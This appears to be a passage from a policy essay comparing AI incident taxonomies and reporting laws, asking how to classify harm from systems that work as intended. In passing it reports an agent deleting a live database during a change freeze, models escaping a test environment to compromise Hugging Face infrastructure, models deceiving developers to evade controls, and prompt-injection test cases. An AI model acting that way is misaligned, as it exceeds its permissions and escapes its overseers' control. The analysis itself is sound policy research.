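In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of the taxonomy to far more incidents. They used keywords to filter hundreds of millions of English and Chinese news items, then used a language model to pick out reports of specific AI-related events. Another model grouped reports of the same event. The June 2026 release has 54,386 incidents, built from 264,776 reports, and almost 30% of the incidents have only one report. About 5,000 of the raw articles came from the AI Incident Database.

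RiskNet's causal label has eight types, which combine two entities, two kinds of intent and two timings. The definition leaves out "other" in all three fields, although Slattery and colleagues had needed that value for the intent of 30% of their risks. In RiskNet, a report that does not reveal what the landlord knew is still labelled "intentional" or "unintentional", and the label looks as definite as one based on a court judgment. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the experts' intent label in 78% of test cases.

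Zhang and colleagues also assigned domains. The largest subdomains are:

| Subdomain | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.8% |
| False or misleading information | 11.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 9.1% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5.9% |

None of the six comes from the socioeconomic domain, where one might look for the bus plan. About two-thirds of the reports come from a licensed collection of negative Chinese news about AI, which affects this distribution.

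### The case for two values

A short list of values takes little work to apply. Mylius could process all the raw reports in the AI Incident Database with two model calls per incident. He argues that automation will matter more as reports multiply, and that it lets researchers combine old collections by recoding them. Each extra value would add another boundary for coders to disagree about.

Having few values also makes comparison easier, because fewer can change between versions. The domain taxonomy already varies slightly, with 24 subdomains in the latest version from Slattery and colleagues, 23 in the AI Incident Database's description and 25 in RiskNet. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in its single most relevant subdomain, while Zhang and colleagues allow several per incident. The terms "intentional" and "unintentional" are the same throughout, although RiskNet has no "other" value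 for unclear cases, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with the tracker's.

A better argument comes from the definition itself, because an expectation is easier to document than a wish. If the installer's simulation is in the landlord's inbox, a coder can enter "intentional" without deciding whether the landlord wanted the tenants gone, was indifferent to them or felt bad about it. Grouping purpose with knowledge is also defensible, since many people would say that a landlord who knew exactly how cold the flats would get is more like the one who did it on purpose than the one who commissioned a careful survey.

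### Who shares a cell

The category of human, intentional and post-deployment harm covers very different cases. It includes the voice-cloning fraudster, the landlord who read the simulation, and the hospital whose triage tool makes some patients wait longer. A count of incidents in this category therefore combines crimes, hard bargains and decisions that an ethics committee might have approved.

This matters if somebody acts on the count. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to design interventions, such as training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems. Training would not stop the landlord who read the simulation, because he already understood his software, and it would not stop the fraudster either. A legal minimum temperature for rented flats might stop the landlord, but a regulator who knew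 only that half of all incidents were intentional would have no reason to think of it.

A coder can label both the landlord who never thought about the top floor and one whose faulty sensor shut the boiler down as "unintentional". The entity field might separate the two cases if the coder blames a human for the oversight and the AI system for the breakdown. But in both buildings a person chose to install the software and the software turned the heating down, so a coder could reasonably enter either value for either case.

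As with the grades of intent, the value depends on how the coder describes the harm. The bus plan's harm is intentional if the coder describes it as the estate's lost service, and probably unintentional if described as the patient's illness. Slattery and colleagues give no rule for how specific the expectation must be.

Classifying harm by whether the operator expected it also rewards ignorance. The same harm is coded as intentional if the operator commissioned a study of likely harms before going ahead, but as unintentional if the operator deliberately avoided finding out. The two-value field has no equivalent of recklessness or negligence.

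### Can the risk domain separate them?

A defender of the scheme can reply that readers can combine the intent field with other fields. Slattery and colleagues cross entity and intent with their domains to show that this can give more insight. Fraud would go under the domain of malicious actors and misuse, and a broken boiler controller under system failures. If a third domain held harmful deployments that worked as intended, crossing it with intent would identify them.

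The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. None is specifically for physical harm. Mylius noticed this gap and the lack of categories for financial loss and property damage, and added a separate severity scale that covers all three. The scale is useful for recording how badly the tenant was hurt, but it doesn't help classify the cause.

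The socioeconomic domain comes closest to covering the bus plan. The detailed notes for its subdomain on power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits include people who lose access to essential services in which AI is embedded. But the short description is about power and resources accumulating with those who own or control powerful AI, and a council trying to save money on buses is a poor example of that. The subdomain on competitive dynamics contains the taxonomy's clearest account of accepted harm. Slattery and colleagues compare AI to the fossil fuel industry and warn that profit-focused developers may let their technologies cause "widespread externalities". However, this subdomain is about races between companies or states, so it doesn't fit the landlord's case.

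The detailed notes on the "lack of capability or robustness" subdomain describe a healthcare system that sets "technically effective but immoral" treatment priorities. The notes count this as a failure on the grounds that the system cannot reason about ethics. A triage tool that applied exactly the priorities its hospital had chosen could easily end up in the same subdomain as software with bugs.

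For several of these subdomains, Slattery and colleagues also report how the 74 documents presented intent. The figures describe risks discussed in the literature, not incidents.

| Subdomain | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 5% | 72% | 23% |
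| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 40% | 45% | 15% |

For fraud and lack of capability, the domain nearly determines the intent, so combining the two fields adds little information. Intent is most evenly split in the socioeconomic subdomains, where some of the systems that work as their operators intended would probably be classified. The intent field could be most useful there, if coders apply the definition consistently.

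The reply is therefore partly right. A researcher could search for incidents that are human-caused and intentional, then remove the malicious-actor domain and attacks on AI systems. The remaining incidents would probably include the bus plan, if the coder had counted the lost service as the harm, and perhaps the landlord who read the simulation. They would also include anyone who had deliberately built a biased system. The search would miss the hospital if a coder had blamed the AI system, and it would miss every operator who hadn't expected the harm. The search takes little effort and gives her a shortlist, but she would still have to read the reports to see which cases belong on it.

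## The view that incident reporting is for failures and breaches

On this view, people report incidents so that engineers can prevent repeats, and a harm that the operator chose needs a different remedy, which is one reason to leave it out of an incident database. If the landlord who read the simulation sent his case to the software's engineers, they would find nothing to repair, because the program lowered the heating as he had set it to. A legal minimum temperature, a lawsuit or an election might help the tenant, but a software update would help only if the landlord agreed to install it.

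Experience in other industries gives this view some support. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. They distinguish learning how to prevent accidents from accountability, which brings corrections or penalties after an accident. Few systems attempt both, because people are reluctant to volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. US aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. If the same form were also used to accuse airlines of knowingly putting passengers at risk, staff might be more careful about what they wrote.

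Listing such cases also raises the question of who should judge them. The council that cut the estate's bus service made a choice about public money, and residents can challenge it at a meeting, in court or at the next election. An editor who lists the plan alongside broken chatbots implies that something went wrong with it, but the council and the residents disagree about whether anything did.

However, this argument holds only if people can tell a failure from a choice when a report arrives. The Uber engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake became known only later, so a database limited to failures would have accepted the crash in the mistaken belief that the system had failed. Wei and Heim's evidence doesn't show that a database needs this limit either. They define incidents by their effects, and they suggest building separate reporting systems where learning and accountability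 conflict.

### A vocabulary for what broke

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed a scheme for engineers who want to learn from the AIID. By "open source" they mean that the incidents are publicly known, usually without any official finding about the cause. The scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), has three sets of tags:

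- **Goals** describe what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition.
- **Methods** describe how its developers built it, for instance with a particular kind of neural network.
- **Failures** give the technical causes of the harm, such as training data that did not represent the people affected.

In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The coder takes the system's goal, translation, from the news reports. She then uses earlier translation incidents in the database and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods and then the likely failures, which here are distributional bias and limited training data. She links each tag to a passage in the reports, explains her reasoning in a comment, and marks the tag "known" if she is nearly certain of it or "potential" if she is less sure but thinks it likely.

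Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Roughly half the tags were "known" and half "potential", and incidents had an average of 3.8 failure causes each. The tags give an engineer with a similar product a list of things to check, even though nobody outside the company knows exactly what happened.

The bus plan has a goal and a method but no technical failure, and Pittaras and McGregor describe no value for the absence of a failure. "Known" and "potential" express confidence that a cause applies, so a coder cannot use them to record that she is confident there was no failure. If she leaves the field empty, the record looks unfinished. She could add a "no technical failure" tag, since the list is open, but it would be an odd entry in a list of failure causes.

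She might also enter a failure that did not happen. The method involves consulting similar incidents, and if several other route planners had used out-of-date passenger data, she might enter that as a "potential" cause of the missed dialysis. However, Pittaras and McGregor planned to add the perspectives of people who work on ethics, governance and human factors, who might be quicker to notice that the council had chosen to save money.

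### Learning from agents that went wrong

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, narrowed the subject further, to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with authority that someone has delegated to them. The registry has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a supporting quotation and fields for matters such as how the event began, how independently the agent acted and whether anyone suffered actual harm. A separate field sorts the records by how they came to light:

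| Class | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: a real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no adversary triggered the event | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every InjecAgent case, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the cases resembles the registry's 92 safety failures, such as when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Engineers can respond to that gap by writing tests without an attacker, and this direct practical use of the records is good evidence for the narrow view.

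The registry excludes non-generative classifiers that rank people or determine their eligibility, as well as audits of biased outputs. Many of the disputed deployments are such classifiers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the registry cannot support general claims about automated discrimination. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Such a company has more use for a catalogue of failures it could prevent than for a catalogue of harmful policies.

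An agent can cause harm by doing as it is told. Suppose a landlord instructs one to send daily legal threats to every tenant on an old lease. The case seems eligible for the registry because the agent uses tools with delegated authority. If the person classifying it regards the landlord as an adversary, she can record an attack and select "misuse" as how the event began. Otherwise, the case falls under "safety failure", the class for events without an adversary, even though the agent did what its operator asked.

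### "Incident or malfunctioning"

The same question arises in law, where the answer determines whether a company must file a report. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an ..." that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
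- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many that companies and governments use in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Developers must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident and take corrective action.

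Most of the Act's rules and enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

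The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The fullest official explanation is in *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission released for comment in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the draft appears to be the latest public version.

The Commission describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation" in performance. A malfunction occurs when a function does not perform as intended or the system falls short of the performance its developer documented. The general examples are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Under this wording, the heating software had no incident in any of the five landlords' buildings.

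The draft also confines the duty to harm from a system's intended purpose or from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. In a typical reportable case, then, the operator uses the system much as the developer intended, but the system does not perform as the developer intended. Some of the draft's more specific examples do not fit that pattern:

| Example in the draft | Must the system have malfunctioned? |
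|---|---|
| A system misreads a medical image and a doctor gives the wrong treatment | Yes |
| A recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender | No, an employer could have wanted this |
| A system that rations electricity relies on a proxy for household income and cuts off poorer areas | No, the utility could have chosen the proxy |
| An insurance tool infers genetic risks from pharmacy purchases and raises people's premiums without their consent | No, this could be what the tool is for |

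The Commission treats the pharmacy tool as a possible serious incident because it breaches people's rights to privacy and equality, even though an insurer might be satisfied with it. In the draft, the Commission also advises against a strict distinction between incidents and malfunctions, and aims to align with the OECD, whose definition covers harm from the mere use of a system. A working system that breaks rights law on a large scale is therefore probably reportable.

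It is less clear whether lawful harm counts as an incident. Suppose the council's route planner were high-risk, which it probably isn't. The patient's illness would qualify as serious harm to health if it put her in hospital. But the council broke no law and the software worked as programmed, so the council and the developer could argue that there had been no incident. The Commission could have used a broader definition. A footnote in its draft quotes the EU's rules on medical devices, whose definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect", and a device can have side effects even when it works perfectly. A court might read the AI Act in a similar way, but the draft gives developers little reason to expect that.

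Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that an incident involves a single system failing on a single occasion. In Germany's fuel market, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination or the failure of any one system. The paper calls on the Commission to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. Even then, someone would have to consider the price rise unexpected, and a fuel company that profits from it might not.

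### Banning the use

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some intended harms. For example, it bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by distorting people's behaviour, whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so an authority does not have to prove the company's intent.

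The Omnibus adds a ban on systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mondaq, a developer breaches the ban by selling a system for that purpose or by selling one without reasonable safety measures, and an operator breaches it by using a system for that purpose. The rule about safety measures covers developers who never intended their systems to make such images, much as a negligence standard would. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

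These bans are the most persuasive case for the narrow view, because an app that reliably produces such images is working well and ought to be illegal. Reporting it to its engineers would achieve nothing. But lawmakers can only ban a practice they know about, and incident records are one way for them to find out. The AIID has a record of thousands of people using the chatbot Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A database that accepted only failures would have had to decide whether Grok had malfunctioned before it could include that record.

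### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can count without confirmed harm.

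The deception rule concerns a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The thresholds for deaths and damage do not obviously depend on anyone's wishes, so a system that worked as intended could in principle cross them, though few would in practice. For example, a frontier model that ran the heating in five thousand blocks could injure more than 50 tenants over several winters, but Gomez and colleagues note that the law is framed around "a single incident" and has no rule for adding cases together.

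New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version of the bill that Wei and Heim discussed in 2025 required companies to report "safety incidents" to the state's attorney general. They contrasted that scope with the EU's, which includes violations of rights. A hiring system that excluded women because the employer wanted it to could therefore be reportable in the EU, but would be hard to fit under either state's wording.

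Gomez and colleagues built an escalation framework that sorts incidents by whether they need an international response. They chose to leave out intent, arguing that officials do not need to know it to decide on a response and can rarely establish it at that stage. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. This is a problem for the view that intended harm belongs elsewhere, because in an emergency officials may have to act before they know whether the harm was intended.

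### Who would file the report

The AI Act also requires an operator who identifies a serious incident to inform the developer immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the operator cannot reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duties. But these duties apply only once the operator recognises an incident, and an operator who is satisfied with the system, such as a landlord pleased with his fuel bill, has little reason to look for one.

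Breaches are harder to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Hugging Face could have raised the alarm itself, whereas the landlord's tenant may not even know that software controls her radiators.

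Gomez and colleagues find that, for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only ones who can see the danger before it causes harm, and that they have the least institutional incentive to report it. Vague definitions make this worse. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers, faced with unclear rules on reporting defects, denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers and claimed that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for those faults. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI company could similarly exploit a definition based on "intended" performance.

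Wei and Heim therefore recommend collecting reports from more people, including users, victims and third parties. They cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report problems to regulators, especially if the regulators can act on the reports. One option is to keep a confidential system for engineers and add a separate channel through which citizens' reports could lead to an official audit. Another is a single point of contact that forwards each report to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies.

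A channel for customers would not be enough. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. The tenant did not buy the heating software, so her landlord is the nearest equivalent of a retailer, and she may fear that he will retaliate. Wei and Heim find that fear of retaliation is a main reason individuals do not report, and suggest that some systems should offer anonymity. Anonymity could protect her in a large block, but if only one top-floor tenant went to hospital, the landlord would know who had complained.

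Outside reports also help only if the recipient accepts them. If the authority forwarded the tenant's complaint to the developer and the developer replied that the software had worked as specified, the authority could close the file under a strict reading of "incident".

### Lawful harm without a record

If incident systems accept only failures and breaches, some harms may go unrecorded. The bus plan involves no malfunction that an engineer would report or breach that a regulator would punish. The residents can vote against the council, but they live on one estate, and voters elsewhere may never hear about the dialysis patients. Fifty councils could make similar cuts without anyone noticing a pattern. Leaving such harms to politics works poorly if nobody collects the information that voters and legislators need.

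Gomez and colleagues give another reason such harms go unrecorded. Reporting laws deal with discrete events, but some harm is a "standing condition" that continues at a low level across a large population, without a clear beginning. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which monitor fraud losses continuously and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. A council could track missed dialysis appointments this way without having to decide whether any one of them was an incident.

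Defenders of narrow incident reporting can reply that impact assessments and audits already cover lawful, intended harm. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them. For a deliberate policy, such an assessment has an advantage over an incident report because the operator has to consider who will be worse off while it can still change the plan.

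But the operator writes the assessment, which describes harm the operator expects rather than harm that has happened. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it would probably not cover the bus plan. If the council did write an assessment, Article 27 would require an update only when the council considered that something had changed, so the council would decide whether the patient's illness was a reason to revise it. Audits can examine what happened after deployment, but somebody has to decide which systems to audit. Wei and Heim list audits among the actions that may follow an incident report, and an authority that receives no reports about working systems will have less reason to audit one.

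## The view that harm from working systems needs its own category

The argument for a separate category is that harm like the bus plan's needs remedies other than repairs and penalties, and that nobody will look for those remedies while coders file such cases under failure or misuse. CSET has come closest to creating such a category. It has classified AIID incidents by intent in three schemes, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, and divided them differently each time.

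### "Deliberate or expected"

Coders applied the first scheme, CSETv0, to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives three values for a field called "Probable level of intent":

| Value | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or expected | The system almost certainly acted more or less as at least one of the parties responsible for it expected | 4 |
| Accident | The harm almost certainly arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | 72 |
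| Unclear | The evidence is contradictory or too thin for either label | 24 |

Despite its name, this field mostly records how the system behaved. A coder has to decide whether the system did roughly what somebody expected, which is easier than deciding what that person wanted. The bus plan would be coded "deliberate or expected", because the software forecast passenger numbers and proposed routes as the council had expected. The cases of all five landlords would be coded the same way, even that of the careful one with the gap in his insulation, because the software lowered the heating as it was supposed to. Read literally, the value is close to a category for deployments that were intended but harmful, although it also covers weapons and scams.

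The phrase "at least one" helps when people in an organisation have different expectations of a system. CSET counts a party as responsible if it had operational control over the system, or control over those who did. If the engineer who ran the landlord's software expected what it did but the director had never heard of it, the engineer's expectation might be enough.

The label doesn't match the definition. A coder who sees "intent", "deliberate" and "accident" is likely to consider whether the harm was intended, and nobody on the council deliberately made the patient ill. The AI Incident Database's own captions encourage that reading. In *Incident 10*, a record about a shift-scheduling tool at Starbucks, the field's caption is "Was the incident an accident, intentional, or is the intent unclear?", with no mention of expected behaviour. The count of four may therefore be low because few of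 the 100 incidents involved working systems, or because coders were reluctant to call a harm deliberate.

CSETv0 also had a field for causes within the system that listed three types of failure. "Specification" meant that the system's behaviour differed from what its designer or operator really wanted. "Robustness" meant that changes in its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" meant that people could not adequately monitor or control it. None of these describes the bus plan. Coders could leave the field blank, but then only the intent field would have shown that the planner worked.

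### "Designed to do harm"

CSET based its second scheme, CSETv1, on a year's experience of coding those incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind it. For an AI harm to exist, an entity must have experienced a harm, or a reasonable chance of one, that a coder can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Intent is not part of the definition, and Hoffmann and Frase note that a system can harm people even when it "functions as expected and is operated as intended". The bus plan therefore qualifies, provided that the patient would have stayed well if the software had been absent or behaved differently.

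Coders record intent separately, and their answer does not affect whether an incident counts as an AI harm. The question in the AI Incident Database is "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The definition beneath it allows for at least three answers: the system was not "designed to do harm", it was and the reported harm was the one its designers expected, or it was and the reported harm was a different one.

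CSET changed the question from whether the system acted as expected to whether somebody built it to hurt people. This improves the classification of weapons. CSETv0 would have classified a drone strike on the wrong building as an accident, like a mistranslated post, while CSETv1 classifies the drone as a harmful system that caused an unexpected harm.

A CSETv1 coder would answer "no" for the bus plan, as she would for the mistranslated post, so the intent field no longer distinguishes a working system from a broken one. She would also answer "no" for four of the five landlords. For the fifth, who wants his tenants out, the answer depends on whether she follows the field's question or its definition. He fits the question because he deployed the software to make the flats cold, but the definition requires a system designed to do harm, and nobody designed the software for that.

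Other CSETv1 fields would still record what happened to the residents. Coders note whether an incident affected access to public services, such as health care and transport, and whether a group was treated differently because of a characteristic like disability or geography. But these fields would not distinguish the bus plan from a route planner that had crashed.

CSET has stopped annotating incidents. According to its updated documentation (CSET, 2023), it developed and applied the CSETv1 scheme between June 2022 and June 2024, covering nearly 300 incidents. The AIID had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, so roughly three-quarters of them never received a CSETv1 code. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives totals for fields such as sector and the basis of discrimination but not for intent, so it has no figure to compare with the four "deliberate or expected" incidents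 in CSETv0.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* still uses part of the scheme. It rates the severity of harm in 13 categories, ten of which come from CSET. But its intent field comes from Slattery and colleagues, so new incidents are not coded for whether somebody designed the system to cause harm.

### Six mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann classified incidents by how the harm came about, instead of treating intent as one field among many. CSET's coders had traced the "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from an AI system's deployment to somebody being hurt, in more than 200 incidents, and she looked for recurring patterns in these chains. People and systems made errors, some users meant to do harm, and occasionally introducing a system into a particular setting was harmful on its own. From these patterns she derived six mechanisms, three intentional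 and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Who intends it | Remedies Hoffmann discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Somebody designs and develops a system for harmful purposes | Developer and, usually, user | Bans, or strict oversight where society accepts the harm |
| AI misuse | Somebody uses a system for harm against its developer's intentions | User or operator | Limits on access and outputs, testing for misuse |
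| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what a system does or stops it from acting | Attacker | Security for the whole system, with backups for essential outputs |
| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output | Nobody | Standards, testing, ways to challenge decisions |
| Failures of human oversight | People working with a system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes | Nobody | Better interfaces, research on how people rely on machines |
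| Integration harm | A working system has unintended consequences in the setting where somebody deploys it | Nobody | Impact assessments before deployment |

Hoffmann then applied the six mechanisms to 200 incidents drawn at random from the AIID, because CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023, with additions that involved newer kinds of AI. An incident could have more than one mechanism, since attackers often break into a system to misuse it, and a system built to harm can also fail. The exercise was a reasonable check that the mechanisms still covered the incidents in the database, but it did not test whether another coder would have chosen the same ones.

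Integration harm is the mechanism closest to a separate category for working systems. Hoffmann applies it to systems that function as intended, were not meant to cause harm, and are not being attacked or misused, so it does not cover every system that works as its operator wants. She says it is often overlooked because it is hard to anticipate everything a deployment will affect.

### One cold flat, three mechanisms

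A deployment that its operator wanted can count as harm by design, misuse or integration harm. The choice depends on whether the operator was aiming at the harm and, if so, whether the developer shared that aim. The landlord's building could produce all three:

- A company sells software that finds tenants on old, cheap leases and chills their flats until they leave, and the landlord buys it for that purpose. This is harm by design.
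- The landlord buys ordinary heating software and uses its zone controls to drive the same tenants out. This is misuse, because the developer had no such aim.
- The landlord uses the ordinary software to save fuel, and the top floor gets dangerously cold. This is integration harm.

The tenant is equally cold in each case, and the software does what the landlord wants. A researcher studying all such deployments would have to combine the three categories and then exclude the cases that don't belong. Hoffmann's misuse category, for example, also covers people who exploit a system that somebody else operates, as when trolls reported TikTok videos en masse and got the platform's moderation software to take them down, which TikTok did not want.

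The developer's aim matters to Hoffmann because it determines whom a remedy should target. A ban on the eviction software would stop the first landlord from buying it, but would not affect the second, whose software has a legitimate use. Outsiders often cannot tell the two situations apart because they rarely know which AI model a system contains or what its developer built it for. When one organisation is both developer and operator, the category of operator misuse does not apply, and the only question is whether the organisation intended harm.

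Hoffmann's examples show how small the difference between harm by design and integration harm can be. She classifies online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products as harm by design. She classifies Starbucks's scheduling tool as integration harm, because she thinks it unlikely that the company adopted it to cause its staff hardship. All of these companies were presumably trying to make money, but Bentham's distinction between means and side effects may explain why she treats them differently. Pushing rivals' products down the page was the means by which the marketplaces would sell more of their own. The hardship at Starbucks was a side effect, since the company would have saved just as much if its staff had not minded the changing shifts.

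The landlord's case is hard to classify if he saves fuel with software whose licence prohibits its use in homes. Hoffmann limits misuse to malicious use, excluding cases such as students who get AI to do their homework, so the landlord is not misusing the software in her sense. But integration harm requires that nobody is misusing the system, and breaking a licence is misuse in the everyday sense. The sensible classification is integration harm, assuming she means malicious misuse in both categories.

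### The default when intent is unclear

Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum and that her two halves simplify it. Many incidents lie between obvious attacks and consequences that nobody could have foreseen. In some, developers or operators neglected to consider the effects, and in others they showed "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". These cases blur the line between harm by design and integration harm. To place them with certainty, a coder would need to know how the organisations made their decisions, which is seldom public. Hoffmann therefore assumes that the harm in these cases was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise.

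The rule moves most accepted harms into the unintentional half. It classifies the case of the landlord who ignored the installer's warning as integration harm, along with the case of the landlord who never thought about the top floor. The case of the landlord who read the simulation is also integration harm, as long as he doesn't disclose it.

The classification would be less clear if the simulation came out. It would prove that he knew about the cold, but Hoffmann doesn't specify whether knowledge is enough to make a harm intentional. She describes integration harm as "an unintended side effect rather than a stated goal". The cold was a side effect of saving fuel, and few operators state a goal of harming people, so a coder who had seen the simulation could still classify the case as integration harm. Under the MIT definition, the same document would be enough to classify the harm as intentional.

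Presuming in the operator's favour fairly protects operators from accusations based on a coder's hunch, but so did the "unclear" value in CSETv0, which coders used for 24 of their 100 incidents. The default has the same drawback as RiskNet's lack of an "other" value, because a count of unintentional incidents will include some that were coded that way only because evidence was missing.

When Hoffmann could not tell whether an incident was harm by design or misuse, which happened 48 times in the random sample, she reported it as undetermined. She could have done the same for cases on the border between harm by design and integration harm. She does suggest that future work could divide intent into finer grades.

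### A remedy for each mechanism

The main argument for separating the mechanisms is that each needs a different response. Hoffmann points out that security measures may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. Performance standards, she adds, can prevent some failures without making human supervisors more attentive. She also warns against regulating systems by their general capability, often measured by the computing power used to train them, because simple, single-purpose systems can do serious harm in the wrong setting.

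The bus plan supports Hoffmann's view. The planner's forecasts were accurate, so the planner would have passed performance tests, and there was no attack for security staff to stop. An impact assessment might have helped. Hoffmann wants these assessments to cover a specific use in a specific place, involve the people affected, and influence both the system's design and the decision to deploy it. A council that had asked the dialysis clinic how its patients travelled could have kept one bus running on treatment days.

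However, by the same argument, integration harm seems too broad. An assessment helps an operator who has not noticed a harm, but not the landlord, who has already seen it in the simulation. The legal minimum temperature might stop him, but it resembles the prohibitions Hoffmann recommends for unacceptable harm by design. If categories should follow remedies, harms an operator accepted and harms he failed to foresee need separate categories, but her default rule puts them together. Consulting the tenants could narrow the gap, but only if their objections could stop the landlord.

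The mechanism is also a weaker guide to the remedy for unintentional harm in general. Hoffmann writes that an attacker or a malicious user gives policymakers a specific target, whereas integration harm usually calls for several measures and involves more people. A legislator could therefore infer from the label "integration harm" that fixing the software is unlikely to be enough, but not whether she should look to housing law, labour law or the council's budget.

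### Purpose without motive

Coders can avoid guessing at motives by comparing the use that caused the harm with the system's intended use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents and what companies disclose, includes a field for this comparison. The field's two main terms come from the EU AI Act, which distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The instructions tell coders to base their judgment on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". Coders enter "within_purpose" if somebody used the system for what it is evidently for, and "misuse" if the use departed from that purpose, including when the system worked as designed but somebody used it to cause harm.

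The bus plan is within purpose because the council used a route planner to plan routes. The landlord who saves fuel with ordinary heating software is also within purpose. A coder can decide this without knowing whether he had read a simulation, ignored a warning or never thought about the top floor. If he uses the zone controls to drive tenants out, his case is misuse.

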